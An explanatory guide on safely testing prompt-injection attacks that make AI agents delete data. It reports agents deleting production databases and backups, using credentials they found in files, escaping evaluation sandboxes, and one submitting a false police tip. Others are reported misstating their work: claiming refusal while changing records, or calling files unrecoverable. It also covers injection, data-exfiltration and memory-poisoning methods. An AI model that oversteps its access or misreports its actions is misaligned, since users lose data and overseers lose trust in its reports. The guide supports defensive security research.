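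The other objection is that a deletion within one account shows only that a user's own agent removed that user's own file. Using separate attacker and victim accounts normally solves this for an indirect injection, because if the agent can delete the test victim's files, it can presumably delete those of any user with the same product and settings.

If a report claims that a flaw breaks the separation between accounts, the proof has to show the agent serving one account reaching something that only the other should control. Deleting the victim's file through the victim's own agent does not show this. For example, OWASP describes a document assistant that reaches everyone's files through one privileged login. Deleting a decoy in the account that sent the request would look the same whether or not that login was privileged.

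A harmless marker can also prove that the separation between accounts has failed. Check Point found a flaw in the containers, or isolated environments, in which ChatGPT runs code. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, containers belonging to different accounts couldn't communicate directly, but all of them could reach one internal service and attach notes to items there. The researchers wrote a note from one account's container and read it from another's moments later, which was enough to prove the failure. They then had ChatGPT fetch email from a connected Gmail account and deliver it to the attacker's session. This demonstrated a much more serious consequence, for which a test mailbox with a few invented messages is enough.

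A test on two accounts can't show that every customer is exposed, since a company may protect business accounts differently from new trial accounts. But the company can check this in its own access rules, so the researcher doesn't have to attack a third account.

### Two chatbots and their databases

Decoys are harder to set up when a chatbot is connected to an organization's shared database and the researcher has no records in it. In two published tests of such chatbots, the tester ended up reading real rows.

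In *Dumping a Database with an AI Chatbot*, Kuldeep Pandya, who tests clients' systems for the security company Synack, describes a login page that accepted any username and led to a chatbot. The chatbot said it could look up employee data and run SQL database queries. Pandya asked how many departments the organization had, and the chatbot answered 73. It then returned ten rows from the table of departments. Pandya considered the flaw ready to report at this point but wanted more evidence. The chatbot supplied its database username, "postgres", and a list of tables. Pandya then took ten rows from a table of people and submitted the report, which Synack accepted and rewarded.

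Pandya had some reason to want more evidence, because everything up to that point was text from a chatbot, and the model could have made up the number 73. It could also have made up the ten employees, so the last step exposed real people without removing the doubt.

A calculation would have been better evidence. The researcher picks a random string, asks the chatbot to have the database compute its hash, and computes the hash separately. A match shows that some program executed the request, because a language model is very unlikely to produce the right hash unaided. A query in PostgreSQL, the database system whose default administrator is called "postgres", can also check whether the current user may read or delete from a given table, without returning any of its rows. These results and the number of rows in the table of people would have supported a report that anyone could read the employee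 records, and perhaps delete them. The owner could then have confirmed the queries in the database's log.

An earlier version of Microsoft's testing rules allowed a tester to prove administrator access to a database through a flaw in its queries, but not to then run operating-system commands. Applying that principle to Pandya's test would suggest stopping after identifying the database user and its permissions.

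The other test involved ten times as many rows. In Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness* (2026), a tester at the firm describes finding a client's chatbot, still in development, on the open internet. The site automatically logged the tester in as an administrator and displayed the chat history. The tester writes that this alone would have counted as a high-risk finding. An hour of attempted prompt injection failed, but the chatbot explained that it passed SQL queries to other agents and listed the tables they could use. The tester asked for the whole of a table that apparently held customer data. The chatbot replied that the table was too large and offered the first hundred entries, which the tester accepted. The client took the site offline before the end of the business day.

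A development site may well contain dummy data, and the tester could tell from the rows that these were real customers, but the client could have checked that in its own records. The administrator session, the list of tables, a row count and a phone call would have been enough to prove the impact. If the client had wanted a demonstration of the chatbot's access, it could have added one invented customer for the tester to retrieve. The hundred rows probably made the report more striking, and perhaps the response quicker. However, the people in the table had not agreed to such tests, although Black Lantern Security's client may have.

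Deletion would have been a worse proof in both cases, because every row within reach belonged to someone else. For tests of this kind, Synapxe's policy prohibits both reading specific sensitive records and creating, altering or deleting any record in the database. Testers can still use facts about the database, such as its user and permissions, which are usually enough proof.

### Deletion in training labs and advisories

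A researcher who learned this work from exercises may still think of deletion as the normal way to finish. In PortSwigger's online labs, learners attack an invented website. To solve *Exploiting LLM APIs with excessive agency*, the learner gets a chatbot to delete a user called carlos. The same user must be deleted in *Indirect prompt injection*, in *Exploiting insecure output handling in LLMs*, where the model's output carries a malicious script into his browser, and in *Exploiting AI agents to trigger secondary vulnerabilities*, where the learner steers an AI security scanner into an internal network. In *Exploiting vulnerabilities in LLM APIs*, the learner deletes one of carlos's text files instead of his account. A newer lab is titled *Exploiting AI agents to perform destructive actions*.

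The labs probably end with deleting the user carlos because software has to score them automatically. PortSwigger warns that the live models in its labs are unpredictable, so the wording of a reply would be a poor test of success. Software can check definitively whether a user still exists, and the same check works whether the learner used a direct request, a hidden instruction or a malicious script. Carlos is fictional, so the deletion harms nobody.

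PortSwigger can score a theft just as reliably. To solve *Exploiting AI agents to exfiltrate sensitive information*, the learner has to submit carlos's API key, a secret code that gives a program access to a service. PortSwigger planted the key, so the software only has to compare it with the learner's answer.

The labs' methods are a poor guide to testing live systems even before the final step. PortSwigger's solution to the excessive agency lab has the learner display the entire users table, including passwords, before deleting a user. On a real site, displaying that table would expose every customer's password to prove something that a permission check could have shown.

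Even in a lab, it can be unclear what a deletion removed. Benjamin (2024), in *Indirect prompt injection LLM attacks email doesn't delete with account*, reported on PortSwigger's forum that he could no longer log in to an account the chatbot had deleted, but the site still would not accept its email address for a new registration. The failed login showed that the account no longer worked, but not that the site had erased everything connected with it.

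Security advisories use deletion for a different purpose, to show readers quickly what is at stake. *CVE-2024-23751*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), concerns LlamaIndex, a software library that connects language models to data. Versions up to 0.9.34 could turn a plain-English request into an SQL query in a way that let an attacker control the database. In the entry's example, an attacker asks in English to drop (delete) a table of students, which destroys the year's records. Many programmers will recognize the allusion to a 2007 Randall Munroe comic in which a school loses its student records because of a pupil's name.

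An attacker could presumably have used the same flaw to read or alter the students' records, though dropping the table is the easiest of the three to explain in a sentence. The copy of the entry in the OSV database, *CVE-2024-23751* (2024), gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10 and rates its effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability all as high.

Anyone can verify the LlamaIndex example safely by installing an old version on their own computer, filling a table with invented students, dropping it and creating it again. But an outsider testing a hosted product has no private copy of its database. Dropping a table there deletes every customer's rows in it, and only the operator can set up a disposable table for testing.

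## Why agents destroy more than they were asked to

Even when a researcher has permission and targets a disposable file, an agent can delete more than that file. A person deleting a file by hand selects it and sees its name, but an agent has to work out from text which item the request refers to, then write a tool call or command that targets only that item. A mistake at either step can delete thousands of items within seconds.

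Four incidents from 2026 show how agents destroy more than they were asked to. In each, the user had given the agent ordinary work and no attacker was involved. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Jer Crane gives a first-hand account of how PocketOS, Crane's company, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its database in April. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, announced a November loss in a one-sentence post, which PC Format's *Masz prawo być zły* (2026) reproduces. Developers reported the other two incidents on Reddit, one in July and one in September. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026) retells the July post. The September post has since disappeared, but TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* and InternetUA's *Я щось зламав* (2026) describe it. In *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's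 Law Notes*, Cross (2026) cautions that nobody has independently verified that account.

| Incident | What the user asked for | What the agent deleted | Time | What the user recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 24 | A routine task in a test environment | The live database and its backups | 9 seconds | A three-month-old copy at first; accounts of the rest differ |
| Personal website, July | Reworked pages and repairs to the database | The contents of all 22 tables | About ten minutes | Part of the data from backups, with most of the rest replaceable |
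| Stock-options software, September | Changes to copies only | About 55,550 files, of which 48,218 were live | 103 seconds | Nothing, as far as InternetUA reports |
| Law professor's files, November 4 | New page numbers in old lecture notes | The current syllabus and a year of notes | Within a lunch break | Everything, through Dropbox |

All four agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models, but four news stories are not a representative sample, so they are little evidence of how other companies' models compare.

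### A target described in words

People describe files loosely, as "the old notes" or "the test report", while a deletion command needs an exact path or a pattern. If several files fit the description, the model has to choose among them. If it writes a pattern instead, the command deletes everything that matches. A pattern for names that begin with "test" would also match a file called "testimony".

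Baude had not asked Claude to delete anything. According to PC Format, Claude reported that it had accidentally deleted the file with the final syllabus and the main notes from a 2023 class, and that it had found one wrong citation but had not edited the notes. Cross writes that the model version and the program it used to access the files are not public. The cause could therefore be a misread request, a fault in the file tools or permissions that were too broad. The case shows that a loss can go well beyond what the user asked for, but it does not show that loose wording caused it.

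An agent can also exceed a precise request. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study from the data security company Cyera, cites the case of a user who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to close one named cryptocurrency position. The user had specified the goal, but the agent chose the steps, and it wrote and ran code that moved about 1,446 USDT, nearly the user's whole balance in that currency, into another account.

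Injected text adds to the risk because whoever writes it usually can't see the victim's folder and has to describe the target without knowing what else fits the description. A researcher who owns both accounts can give the decoy a name unlike any other in the folder, but the agent still decides how to delete it.

### Live data mistaken for test data

Software companies normally keep a production system, which customers use, and a separate staging or test system for trying out changes. The two are often nearly identical by design. They may have the same tables, accept the same commands, and differ only in an address stored in a settings file.

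In the July incident, the developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to a website's live database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems on its own. Antipov explains that the agent used the database tool Prisma to run a command that compares versions of a database's structure. To make the comparison, Prisma empties a scratch database and rebuilds it from a folder of recorded changes. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead, so Prisma emptied that database and rebuilt it from out-of-date records. The tables for blog posts and API keys disappeared entirely because those records didn't include them.

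The command was dangerous because of a single argument, the address. Its stated purpose was comparison, so a safeguard that looks only for words such as "delete" or "drop" would have missed it, and a user asked to approve the command might well have missed it too.

A similar confusion seems to have caused the deletion at PocketOS. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether staging shared the volume with the other environment.

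The model generated this reply afterward, so it may or may not describe what led to the deletion, although Crane treats it as a confession. The reply does fit Crane's description of Railway's access tokens, which were not limited to one environment. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* faults PocketOS for running the agent against live infrastructure instead of keeping it strictly in a test environment. This is consistent with Crane's account, because the agent was working in staging but could reach production.

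### Credentials found along the way

The agent at PocketOS could delete the volume only after it looked for an API token, a code that lets a program act on an account, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane says Railway gave no warning that the token allowed any action available through Railway's interface, including deleting volumes. The agent sent one request to delete the volume, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation.

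An agent can do more than the login its user gave it allows. If it can read files, it can also use any password or token in them, with whatever rights the issuer attached. A token's name or original purpose doesn't show what those rights are.

A researcher who runs a test on an everyday computer may have tokens on it for an employer's cloud account, a client's repository or a private mailbox. If the agent can't delete the decoy with its own permissions, it could find another credential and succeed with that. The test would then have reached a system whose owner never agreed to it. The result would also be misleading, because the deletion wouldn't show what the product under test has permission to do.

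### Folders and records that lead elsewhere

A test folder can contain paths that lead outside it. In September, a developer of software for analyzing historical stock-option data asked Claude Code to copy the relevant files, then correct and test the copies. Cross quotes the instruction as "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original."

The job included rebuilding a test environment that the developer called the mirror. InternetUA reports that the mirror contained 614 directory junctions, which are Windows pointers that look like ordinary folders to most programs, and that these pointed to the live project. When the agent cleared out the old mirror, it followed the junctions and deleted files in the live project. Of the 55,550 files it deleted, about 7,300 were ones it was supposed to remove, and the other 87% were the originals.

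The agent may have been trying to obey the instruction throughout. Every path it deleted began inside the mirror, so neither the agent nor a person reading its commands could have told from the names that the files were the originals. To find out, they would have had to check what kind of folder each one was.

Online services can have this problem too, and not only in shared folders and calendars. A database may use cascading deletes, where deleting one record also deletes the records that depend on it. Removing a customer, for example, would also remove the customer's orders, invoices and messages. This is often intentional, but an outsider can't see the rule before triggering it. A researcher who deletes a made-up user could therefore also delete a project that colleagues had since shared with that user.

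### Backups within reach

A backup offers no protection against a command that can also delete it, yet many people would accept some risk of a wrong deletion because they have one. Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, and its documentation said that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. PocketOS lost a volume and its backups in one request.

The September developer's project had a similar weakness. It used Git, a program that records successive versions of files, but kept that record on the same computer. According to InternetUA, the agent deleted the stored versions and left only the index, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore their contents. Other Reddit users pointed out that a copy on a remote server would have survived.

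Baude was luckier because Dropbox keeps earlier versions of files on its servers. Claude had wrongly said that the files could not be restored, and a user who believed it might have given up on a year of recoverable work.

Accounts differ on how much data PocketOS recovered. When Crane posted, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. By then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and was reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that PocketOS recovered its data two days after the loss. Halamish and Tokarev, writing a month later, say that some recent data was permanently lost. *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) credits Railway's chief executive with helping to restore data within an hour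 of joining the public discussion, which is hard to reconcile with Crane's complaint about Railway's silence.

If Mallett is right, Railway held a copy that neither Crane nor the deletion command could reach. An operator may be able to restore data that a user can't, but a researcher shouldn't plan a test that relies on a backup unless the operator has confirmed that it exists.

### Retries and repairs

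An agent that gets an error message usually tries again or tries something else. This makes agents useful, but it is risky with deletions, because the deletion may have happened despite the error. Suppose an agent asks a server to delete the newest file in a folder. The server deletes it, but the reply gets lost, so the agent repeats the request and the server deletes what is now the newest file. A request that names a specific file is safer to repeat, because that file is already gone the second time.

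Agents also delete things to repair them. PocketOS lost its database when an agent tried to fix a credential problem. Halamish and Tokarev cite a press report that an AI agent at Amazon Web Services, while troubleshooting, chose to "delete and recreate" part of a production environment. The outage lasted about 13 hours and affected systems for analyzing cloud costs. When a programmer's environment is disposable, starting over is a sensible way to fix a problem, and the programmers' work used to train models presumably includes many examples of it.

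An agent that tries to undo a mistake can do more harm than the mistake did. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it to undo an earlier error. A researcher faces this risk even after a successful test, if the agent notices that it has followed an injected instruction and tries to undo what it did.

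### Different behavior from run to run

A model normally chooses each token partly at random from the likely options, so the same request can lead to different commands. Small differences in the environment, such as an extra file or a slow server reply, can also change what an agent does. One rehearsal without unintended damage is therefore weak evidence that the next run will be safe.

The September developer had more reason for confidence than most, but ten successes were still weak evidence that the next task was safe. InternetUA reports that the first ten of the job's 11 tasks went without trouble. If every task had carried the same independent 5% risk of disaster, ten successes in a row would still have been more likely than not (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Even at a 26% risk, such a streak would have occurred about one time in twenty. The tasks also differed, and the eleventh was the one that rebuilt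 the mirror, so the earlier successes were even weaker evidence about its risk than this calculation suggests.

Bounty programs increase this risk when they ask for a reproducible attack, as OpenAI's does. If an agent goes beyond its target in 2% of runs, a researcher who repeats the test twenty times has about a one in three chance of seeing this at least once (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). The researcher therefore has to use decoys and an account that they are willing to lose on every run.

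### Cyera's collection and the question of frequency

The 2% is invented, and nobody has published a figure that could replace it. Halamish and Tokarev compiled the largest collection of incidents from 7,246 publicly reported records spanning September 2023 to May 2026. They drew on the AI Incident Database, trackers run by the OECD, safety research, the security press and online discussions of software failures. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out cases in which an agent did damage, and group them. The research team then reviewed the results by hand.

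The study includes 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of them, an AI system harmed an organization directly, without an outside attacker. The study also counts 65 incidents of deletion or destroyed code, and attributes them overwhelmingly to coding agents that worked without a confirmation step. In one, a user reported that Claude Code had deleted large parts of the computer's main drive while left unattended for about 40 minutes.

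The study's three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, a total of 218, which matches neither 344 nor 188. Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference or report how often the human reviewers disagreed with the model's sorting. Cyera also has a commercial interest in the subject. *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series that promotes Agent Guardian, the company's product against this kind of risk. These problems are a reason not to rely on the counts, but they don't make the individual incidents doubtful, since many have public sources.

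Even a complete count of incidents would not show how often agents destroy data, because nobody knows how many tasks agents complete without harm. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a steep rise from December, which they connect with the spread of coding agents in companies. If ten times as many people use agents, reports will rise about tenfold even if each task is as safe as before. Publicity also distorts the count, because people share stories about an agent that deletes a database and then apologizes, while a company that restores a folder from backup has little reason to tell anyone. Halamish and Tokarev also think cases are underreported.

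Controlled tests and monitoring can give rates because the total number of tests or outputs is known. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of an Anthropic safety report, says that Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS incident, behaved destructively in 40–48% of Claude Code tests in which the testers had already written the start of the model's output. The newer Mythos Preview did so in 18–25%. These tests provoke the behavior on purpose, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often it occurs in ordinary use. In Anthropic's monitoring, the model circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. However, an agent may produce a hundred outputs in a long task, so up to about 1% of such tasks could still include a circumvention.

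The incidents show that each of these failures can happen with a current model and an ordinary request, and a researcher planning a single test needs to know little more than that. Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which can run any command on a computer. A mail assistant that can delete only one message per call is less able to cause a large loss suddenly, though it could make the call many times.

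### Professional tests that reached real systems

The companies that build the models have had similar trouble in their own tests, which suggests that careless users are not the only cause of these losses. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during pre-release cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company attributed this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet. In the same month, according to Cyera, OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal evaluation had broken out of their closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

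Anthropic followed in October with *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

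Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The choice is telling because Anthropic trains the model and could have given it stricter instructions or further training instead.

In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude model with internet access acted against a real software project, though the institute says no harm resulted.

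Although the police tip was not a deletion, an outside researcher could easily make the same mistake. An agent that can open web pages can fill in a form on any of them, and a form on a real site looks like one on a test site. The laboratory took two months to notice the tip despite having its own monitoring, so a researcher who checks only whether the decoy is gone may never learn what else the agent did.

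### Limits in permissions

People disagreed about whom to blame for these losses. Crane blames Cursor and Railway. In the September case, most Reddit users blamed the developer for neglecting basic practices, according to a bot's summary of the discussion. Both sides still recommend controls outside the model, such as narrower tokens or a copy on another server, and Crane calls a vendor's instructions to a model "advisory, not enforcing".

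An instruction can fail because the model ignores it or misjudges the facts, or because its author didn't foresee the case. In the September incident, the developer had told the agent plainly to leave the originals alone. PocketOS also had safety rules, but the one the agent quoted to Crane prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them, and deleting a cloud volume is not a Git command. The agent applied the rule to the volume only afterward, when explaining what it had done.

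The problem is worse for someone testing a prompt injection. A researcher may write an injected text that asks the model to delete one decoy and nothing else, but that restriction is also only an instruction, and it arrives in a document that the model has learned to treat as untrusted. A model that partly follows the text might carry out the deletion but ignore the restriction.

The researcher also can't count on stopping the agent in time. They may be away at lunch, as Baude was, or the agent may act too fast to interrupt. PocketOS lost its data in nine seconds, and the September agent deleted more than 500 files a second.

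The account, tokens and network therefore have to limit what the agent can do. If its credentials open only a new account containing only decoys, the worst mistake can destroy only decoys, however the model interprets the text. The researcher has to check those rights directly, since PocketOS believed its token was for web domains and the September developer believed the mirror was a copy. If the limits hold, a run that deletes twelve decoys instead of one does no harm, and the extra eleven deletions are worth mentioning to the product's owner.

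## Setting up and running a deletion test

Most of the work in a deletion test comes before the agent runs. The researcher sets up accounts and decoy data, limits what the agent can reach, makes a backup, takes an inventory and writes down when to stop the test. After the agent runs once, the researcher takes a second inventory, restores the decoys and removes whatever the test left behind. Doing these steps out of order can ruin the test. For example, restoring the decoys before taking the second inventory can erase the evidence of the deletion.

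### Accounts and decoy data

The researcher opens two new accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim, and uses them only for the test. This keeps real files away from the agent and lets the researcher show that someone with no right to a file caused its deletion. The attacker's account should have only the access a real attacker would have, such as the ability to email the victim or share one document with them. If it can also edit the victim's folder, a triager can fairly object that the attacker didn't need the agent.

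The researcher should invent the decoy data from scratch, because a real document with the names changed can still identify someone. The data should also look like somebody's real work, since a model may treat a folder of files called "test1" and "test2" differently. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses a workspace for a fictional software engineer, with a coding project, notes on past decisions and financial summaries. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) gives agents ordinary maintenance tasks on an invented online shop in nine database systems. Its test setup is worth copying, but its rates may not carry over to commercial agents because it used small models that run on a laptop.

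Kaya and colleagues marked every fiftieth record in the shop's live data as protected, so that a missing one would show that an agent had deleted data it shouldn't have. This check missed some of the damage, because in 19 of 612 runs of one task, agents deleted live orders without touching a protected record. A researcher with only a few dozen files can check all of them instead of a sample.

Each decoy needs different contents so the researcher can tell them apart if one moves. The target also needs a random name that appears nowhere else in the account. Control files, which the injected text never mentions, belong in other folders and show whether the agent acts on anything other than the target.

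### Limits on what the agent can reach

The agent's login should give access only to the victim's account. If the agent runs on the researcher's own computer, it should run in a new virtual machine (a simulated computer that the researcher can delete afterward) that has no saved passwords, access tokens or synchronized folders.

An agent may also use a login with more privileges that it happens to find, as happened at PocketOS. Kaya and colleagues gave their agents restricted accounts but left an administrator's password in one of the shop's database tables. The agents came across the password in 106 of 4,032 runs and used it in 24 of those, mostly after the database had refused a change that the task required. In a task designed to tempt them, the agents never found the password, but in 127 of 288 runs they tried to log in under an administrator's name they had guessed. The databases rejected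 every guess, but would have accepted one if a default password had still worked.

Limiting which data the agent can reach is safer than limiting which commands it can use. When PostgreSQL or MySQL blocked an agent from emptying or dropping a table, the agent sometimes deleted rows from the same table with a command that was still allowed. Kaya and colleagues saw this in 6 of 36 comparable runs on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

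Blocking commands also means that the researcher is no longer testing the product customers use, because it takes away permissions the AI feature normally has. The feature should keep its usual permissions, in an account where they give it access only to decoys. To check this, the researcher can log in with the agent's credentials and try to open a harmless file of their own stored outside that account, which should fail.

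### Keeping the injected text private

Injected text can work on any agent that reads it, and a researcher cannot control which agents visit a public page. The text should therefore go in a private document shared only with the victim's account, or in an email sent only to the victim's address. For a coding agent, it should go in a private repository whose only members are the two test accounts. Posting it as a comment in a public repository is unsafe even for a minute, because a stranger's agent may read it in that time.

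Some attacks need a web page. If the agent runs on the test machine, the researcher can serve the page from that machine and block outside connections. If the agent runs on the company's servers, the page has to be on the internet, but it can require a login that only the victim's account has. A long, unguessable address gives weaker protection because link previews and browser extensions can leak it. If the product can't open a protected page, the researcher should ask the company for a private place to host it.

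The wording of the text can reduce the harm if it reaches a stranger's agent. If the text names one file by its random name, that agent will have no matching file to delete, whereas an instruction about "all files in this folder" would work anywhere. This is only a backup precaution, because an agent that can't find the named file may choose a similar one.

Researchers also need to keep the injected text away from their own AI assistants. Many people now let an AI feature search their mail and documents, and it could read a draft stored in an everyday account. The draft and any notes about it should stay on the test machine until cleanup.

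### A backup and a first inventory

A backup of the decoys lets every run start from the same state and protects the settings and folders that took time to set up. It has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. When Kaya and colleagues gave agents the databases' default permissions, 392 runs ended in permanent loss. In 215 of these, the only protected data lost were in a backup copy of the orders table, stored next to the original. Most of those agents were following instructions, since the task was to remove everything except a list of named tables and the backup wasn't on the list.

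A backup that nobody has restored may be incomplete or unreadable, so the researcher should restore it once into an empty folder and compare the result with the originals. Comparing hashes makes this exact, because changing even one letter in a file changes its hash. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) certifies a saved state only after restoring five copies and comparing their hashes. For thirty small files, one restored copy is enough.

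The inventory lists each file's path, size and hash, and the contents of the trash. It should also cover sharing settings, connected services, scheduled tasks and the agent's stored memory, because restoring files does not reset these. Kaya and colleagues found that on MySQL and MariaDB, their backup restored all the protected data but left in place an administrator account that the simulated mistake had created. The researcher takes the inventory after the document with the injected text is in place, so that the document's arrival doesn't count as a change, and stores the inventory outside both test accounts.

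The researcher needs to test the comparison before relying on it. They edit one decoy, delete another, move a third and add a new file, then check that the comparison reports all four changes. Kaya and colleagues tested theirs similarly, by causing known damage on every database system. This test can't reveal what the inventory leaves out. If the inventory omits the trash, the comparison will pass but still miss any changes there.

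Another precaution is to run the test without the attack. The victim's agent gets the same request, but the shared document contains only harmless text, and nothing should change. In one of Kaya and colleagues' runs, a read-only task on the Valkey database ended with every object gone, although none of the agent's commands could have removed them. The test software had probably restarted the server, which then loaded an empty data set. A researcher who saw files disappear in that way during an attack would probably blame the injected text.

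### Stop conditions and one run

The researcher writes the stop conditions before the run, because it is easy to explain away a surprise once the attack has worked. For a deletion test, they should include:

- any change to a file or setting other than the target
- any sign of data that the researcher didn't create
- an attempt by the agent to use another login or contact a service outside the test
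- an error that leaves it unclear whether the deletion happened
- the end of a fixed time limit, or of a fixed number of runs

Some programs set their own conditions. The July 2024 version of OpenAI's security bounty rules, for example, required researchers to stop testing and report immediately if a flaw exposed other people's data. The rules also prohibited destroying data, which is another reason to confirm that the test can reach only decoys.

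The researcher also decides beforehand how to stop the agent. Asking it to stop is unreliable, and it may respond by trying to repair what it did. Revoking its access token or disconnecting the virtual machine works whatever the model does. The researcher should test the chosen method once during setup, since some products keep running a task after the user closes the window.

To run the test, the researcher starts a new session in the victim's account and types a request a real user would make, such as asking for a summary of the shared document, without mentioning the target or encouraging the agent. They record the time, the product and model version, the settings and the exact request, and save the log of tool calls if the product provides one. Then they stop, even if nothing seems to have happened.

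### Comparing the state before and after

The tester takes the second inventory before restoring anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that in ZFS and WAFL, two established storage systems, rolling back to an earlier snapshot discards all later changes, including the evidence of what went wrong.

Researchers who build tests for agents use the same kind of comparison. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, gave agents tasks in simulated business software. Each run started with a fresh database, and the test software saved the whole final state before deleting it. A program then compared the starting and final states row by row without using a language model, ignoring columns that always change, such as timestamps.

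In one of Khurdi's tasks, the agent was supposed to stop because a change still needed a committee's approval. An older model, Llama 3.3 70B, altered the database in 12 of 16 runs while reporting that it had refused. A tester who read only its replies would have recorded 12 safe refusals. Khurdi had expected agents in general to do this, but the other models rarely did.

Agents often falsely report success, and these claims can also mislead a second model that reads the transcript. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested five models, with five kinds of prompt, on judging whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The judges tended to accept confident language as a sign of success.

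The researcher needs both inventories because the final state alone can't show what used to be there. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) had one model look for harm in the files and settings an agent had left behind, without a record from before the run. In one case, it couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. A second judge read only the record of the agent's actions. Of 127 real harms, both judges caught 66, only the first caught 33, only the second caught 10, and neither caught 18. A tool-call log is therefore worth saving, even though it can't replace the inventories.

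Setia and colleagues also gave a single judge both kinds of evidence, and it made about half as many checks as the judge that had to rely on the final state (12.6 against 24.1 tool calls per case). People may well do the same. A researcher can avoid this by comparing the inventories before reading the agent's reply.

Some changes take effect later. When asked to free disk space, one of Kaya and colleagues' agents shortened an audit log's retention period from seven days to four. An inventory of files alone would have missed this until the records expired. If the agent can change settings or schedule tasks, the researcher should compare the state again a day later.

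### Twenty decoys and ten controls

Suppose a file-storage service has an assistant that can read, search and delete files. The victim's account has a folder called Planning with 20 decoy files, including the target, "heron-4821-notes". Ten control files are in other folders. The attacker has also shared one document with the victim, which contains an injected request to delete the target by name. The first inventory therefore lists 31 files. A run with a harmless version of the document has changed nothing.

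The researcher, acting as the victim, asks the assistant to summarize the shared document. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| | Before | Clean run | Run that ends the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Present | Missing | Missing |
| Other 19 decoys in Planning | All present | All unchanged | 18 unchanged, 1 missing |
| 10 controls in other folders | All present | All unchanged | 9 unchanged, 1 missing |
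| Attacker's document | Present | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Trash | Empty | 1 file, with the target's hash | 3 files, with the hashes of the missing files |

In the clean run, the assistant writes an ordinary summary and doesn't mention the deletion. The second inventory shows 30 files in place with the same hashes as before, and the log contains one call to the deletion tool. Together with the harmless run, this is good evidence that the attacker's text made the victim's assistant delete the file. The file in the trash has the target's hash, so the assistant moved it there unchanged, and the tester should not report a permanent loss.

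In the other run, the inventory shows that the assistant deleted the target, "heron-notes-old" from the same folder, and an invoice from another folder. Checking only for the target would have missed the last two deletions and made the run look like a success. Those deletions meet the stop condition about changes to other files, so the researcher revokes the assistant's access, saves the log and the second inventory, and doesn't run the test again.

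The log may show why the invoice was deleted. If the assistant searched for "heron notes" and deleted all three results, the invoice was probably among them because its text mentioned a heron. If there is no log, the researcher reports the three missing files and leaves the cause open. Another run might reveal the cause, but it could also delete more files that the researcher didn't expect to lose. The company can investigate using its own records.

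The control file shows whether the assistant went outside the folder. Checks that cover only what the task was meant to change can miss most of the damage. In Khurdi's approval task, three models made 20 forbidden changes, and the original benchmark scored 18 of them as successes because its checks didn't read the changed fields.

### Restoration, cleanup and the agent's memory

Once the evidence is safe, the researcher restores the decoys from the tested backup and compares them with the first inventory. The agent should not do this, since it may miss a file or invent its contents. The researcher then removes the injected document, including copies in the trash and sent mail, the access tokens and connected services added for the test, and any tasks the agent scheduled. This prevents an old test from starting again months later, when the account may contain other data.

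The agent's memory needs the same treatment. Many agents keep notes about the user or project in files and read them at the start of later sessions. Gadgil and colleagues planted three kinds of harmful instruction in such files: to expose a private login key, to install outdated software with known flaws, and to recommend a particular credit card. They ran each test over three sessions. The first and third gave the agent a chance to follow the instruction, and the second gave it an unrelated task. They repeated every sequence ten times.

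Claude Opus 4.7 never followed the instruction to expose the key, but it left the instruction in the file in all ten sequences. It also recognized the credit card instruction as an injection and ignored it, but usually left the user to decide whether to delete it. A weaker model could then follow that instruction in a later session. GPT-5.2 handled the software instruction worse in one respect, because although it didn't install the package, it copied the instruction into the most trusted file in the workspace.

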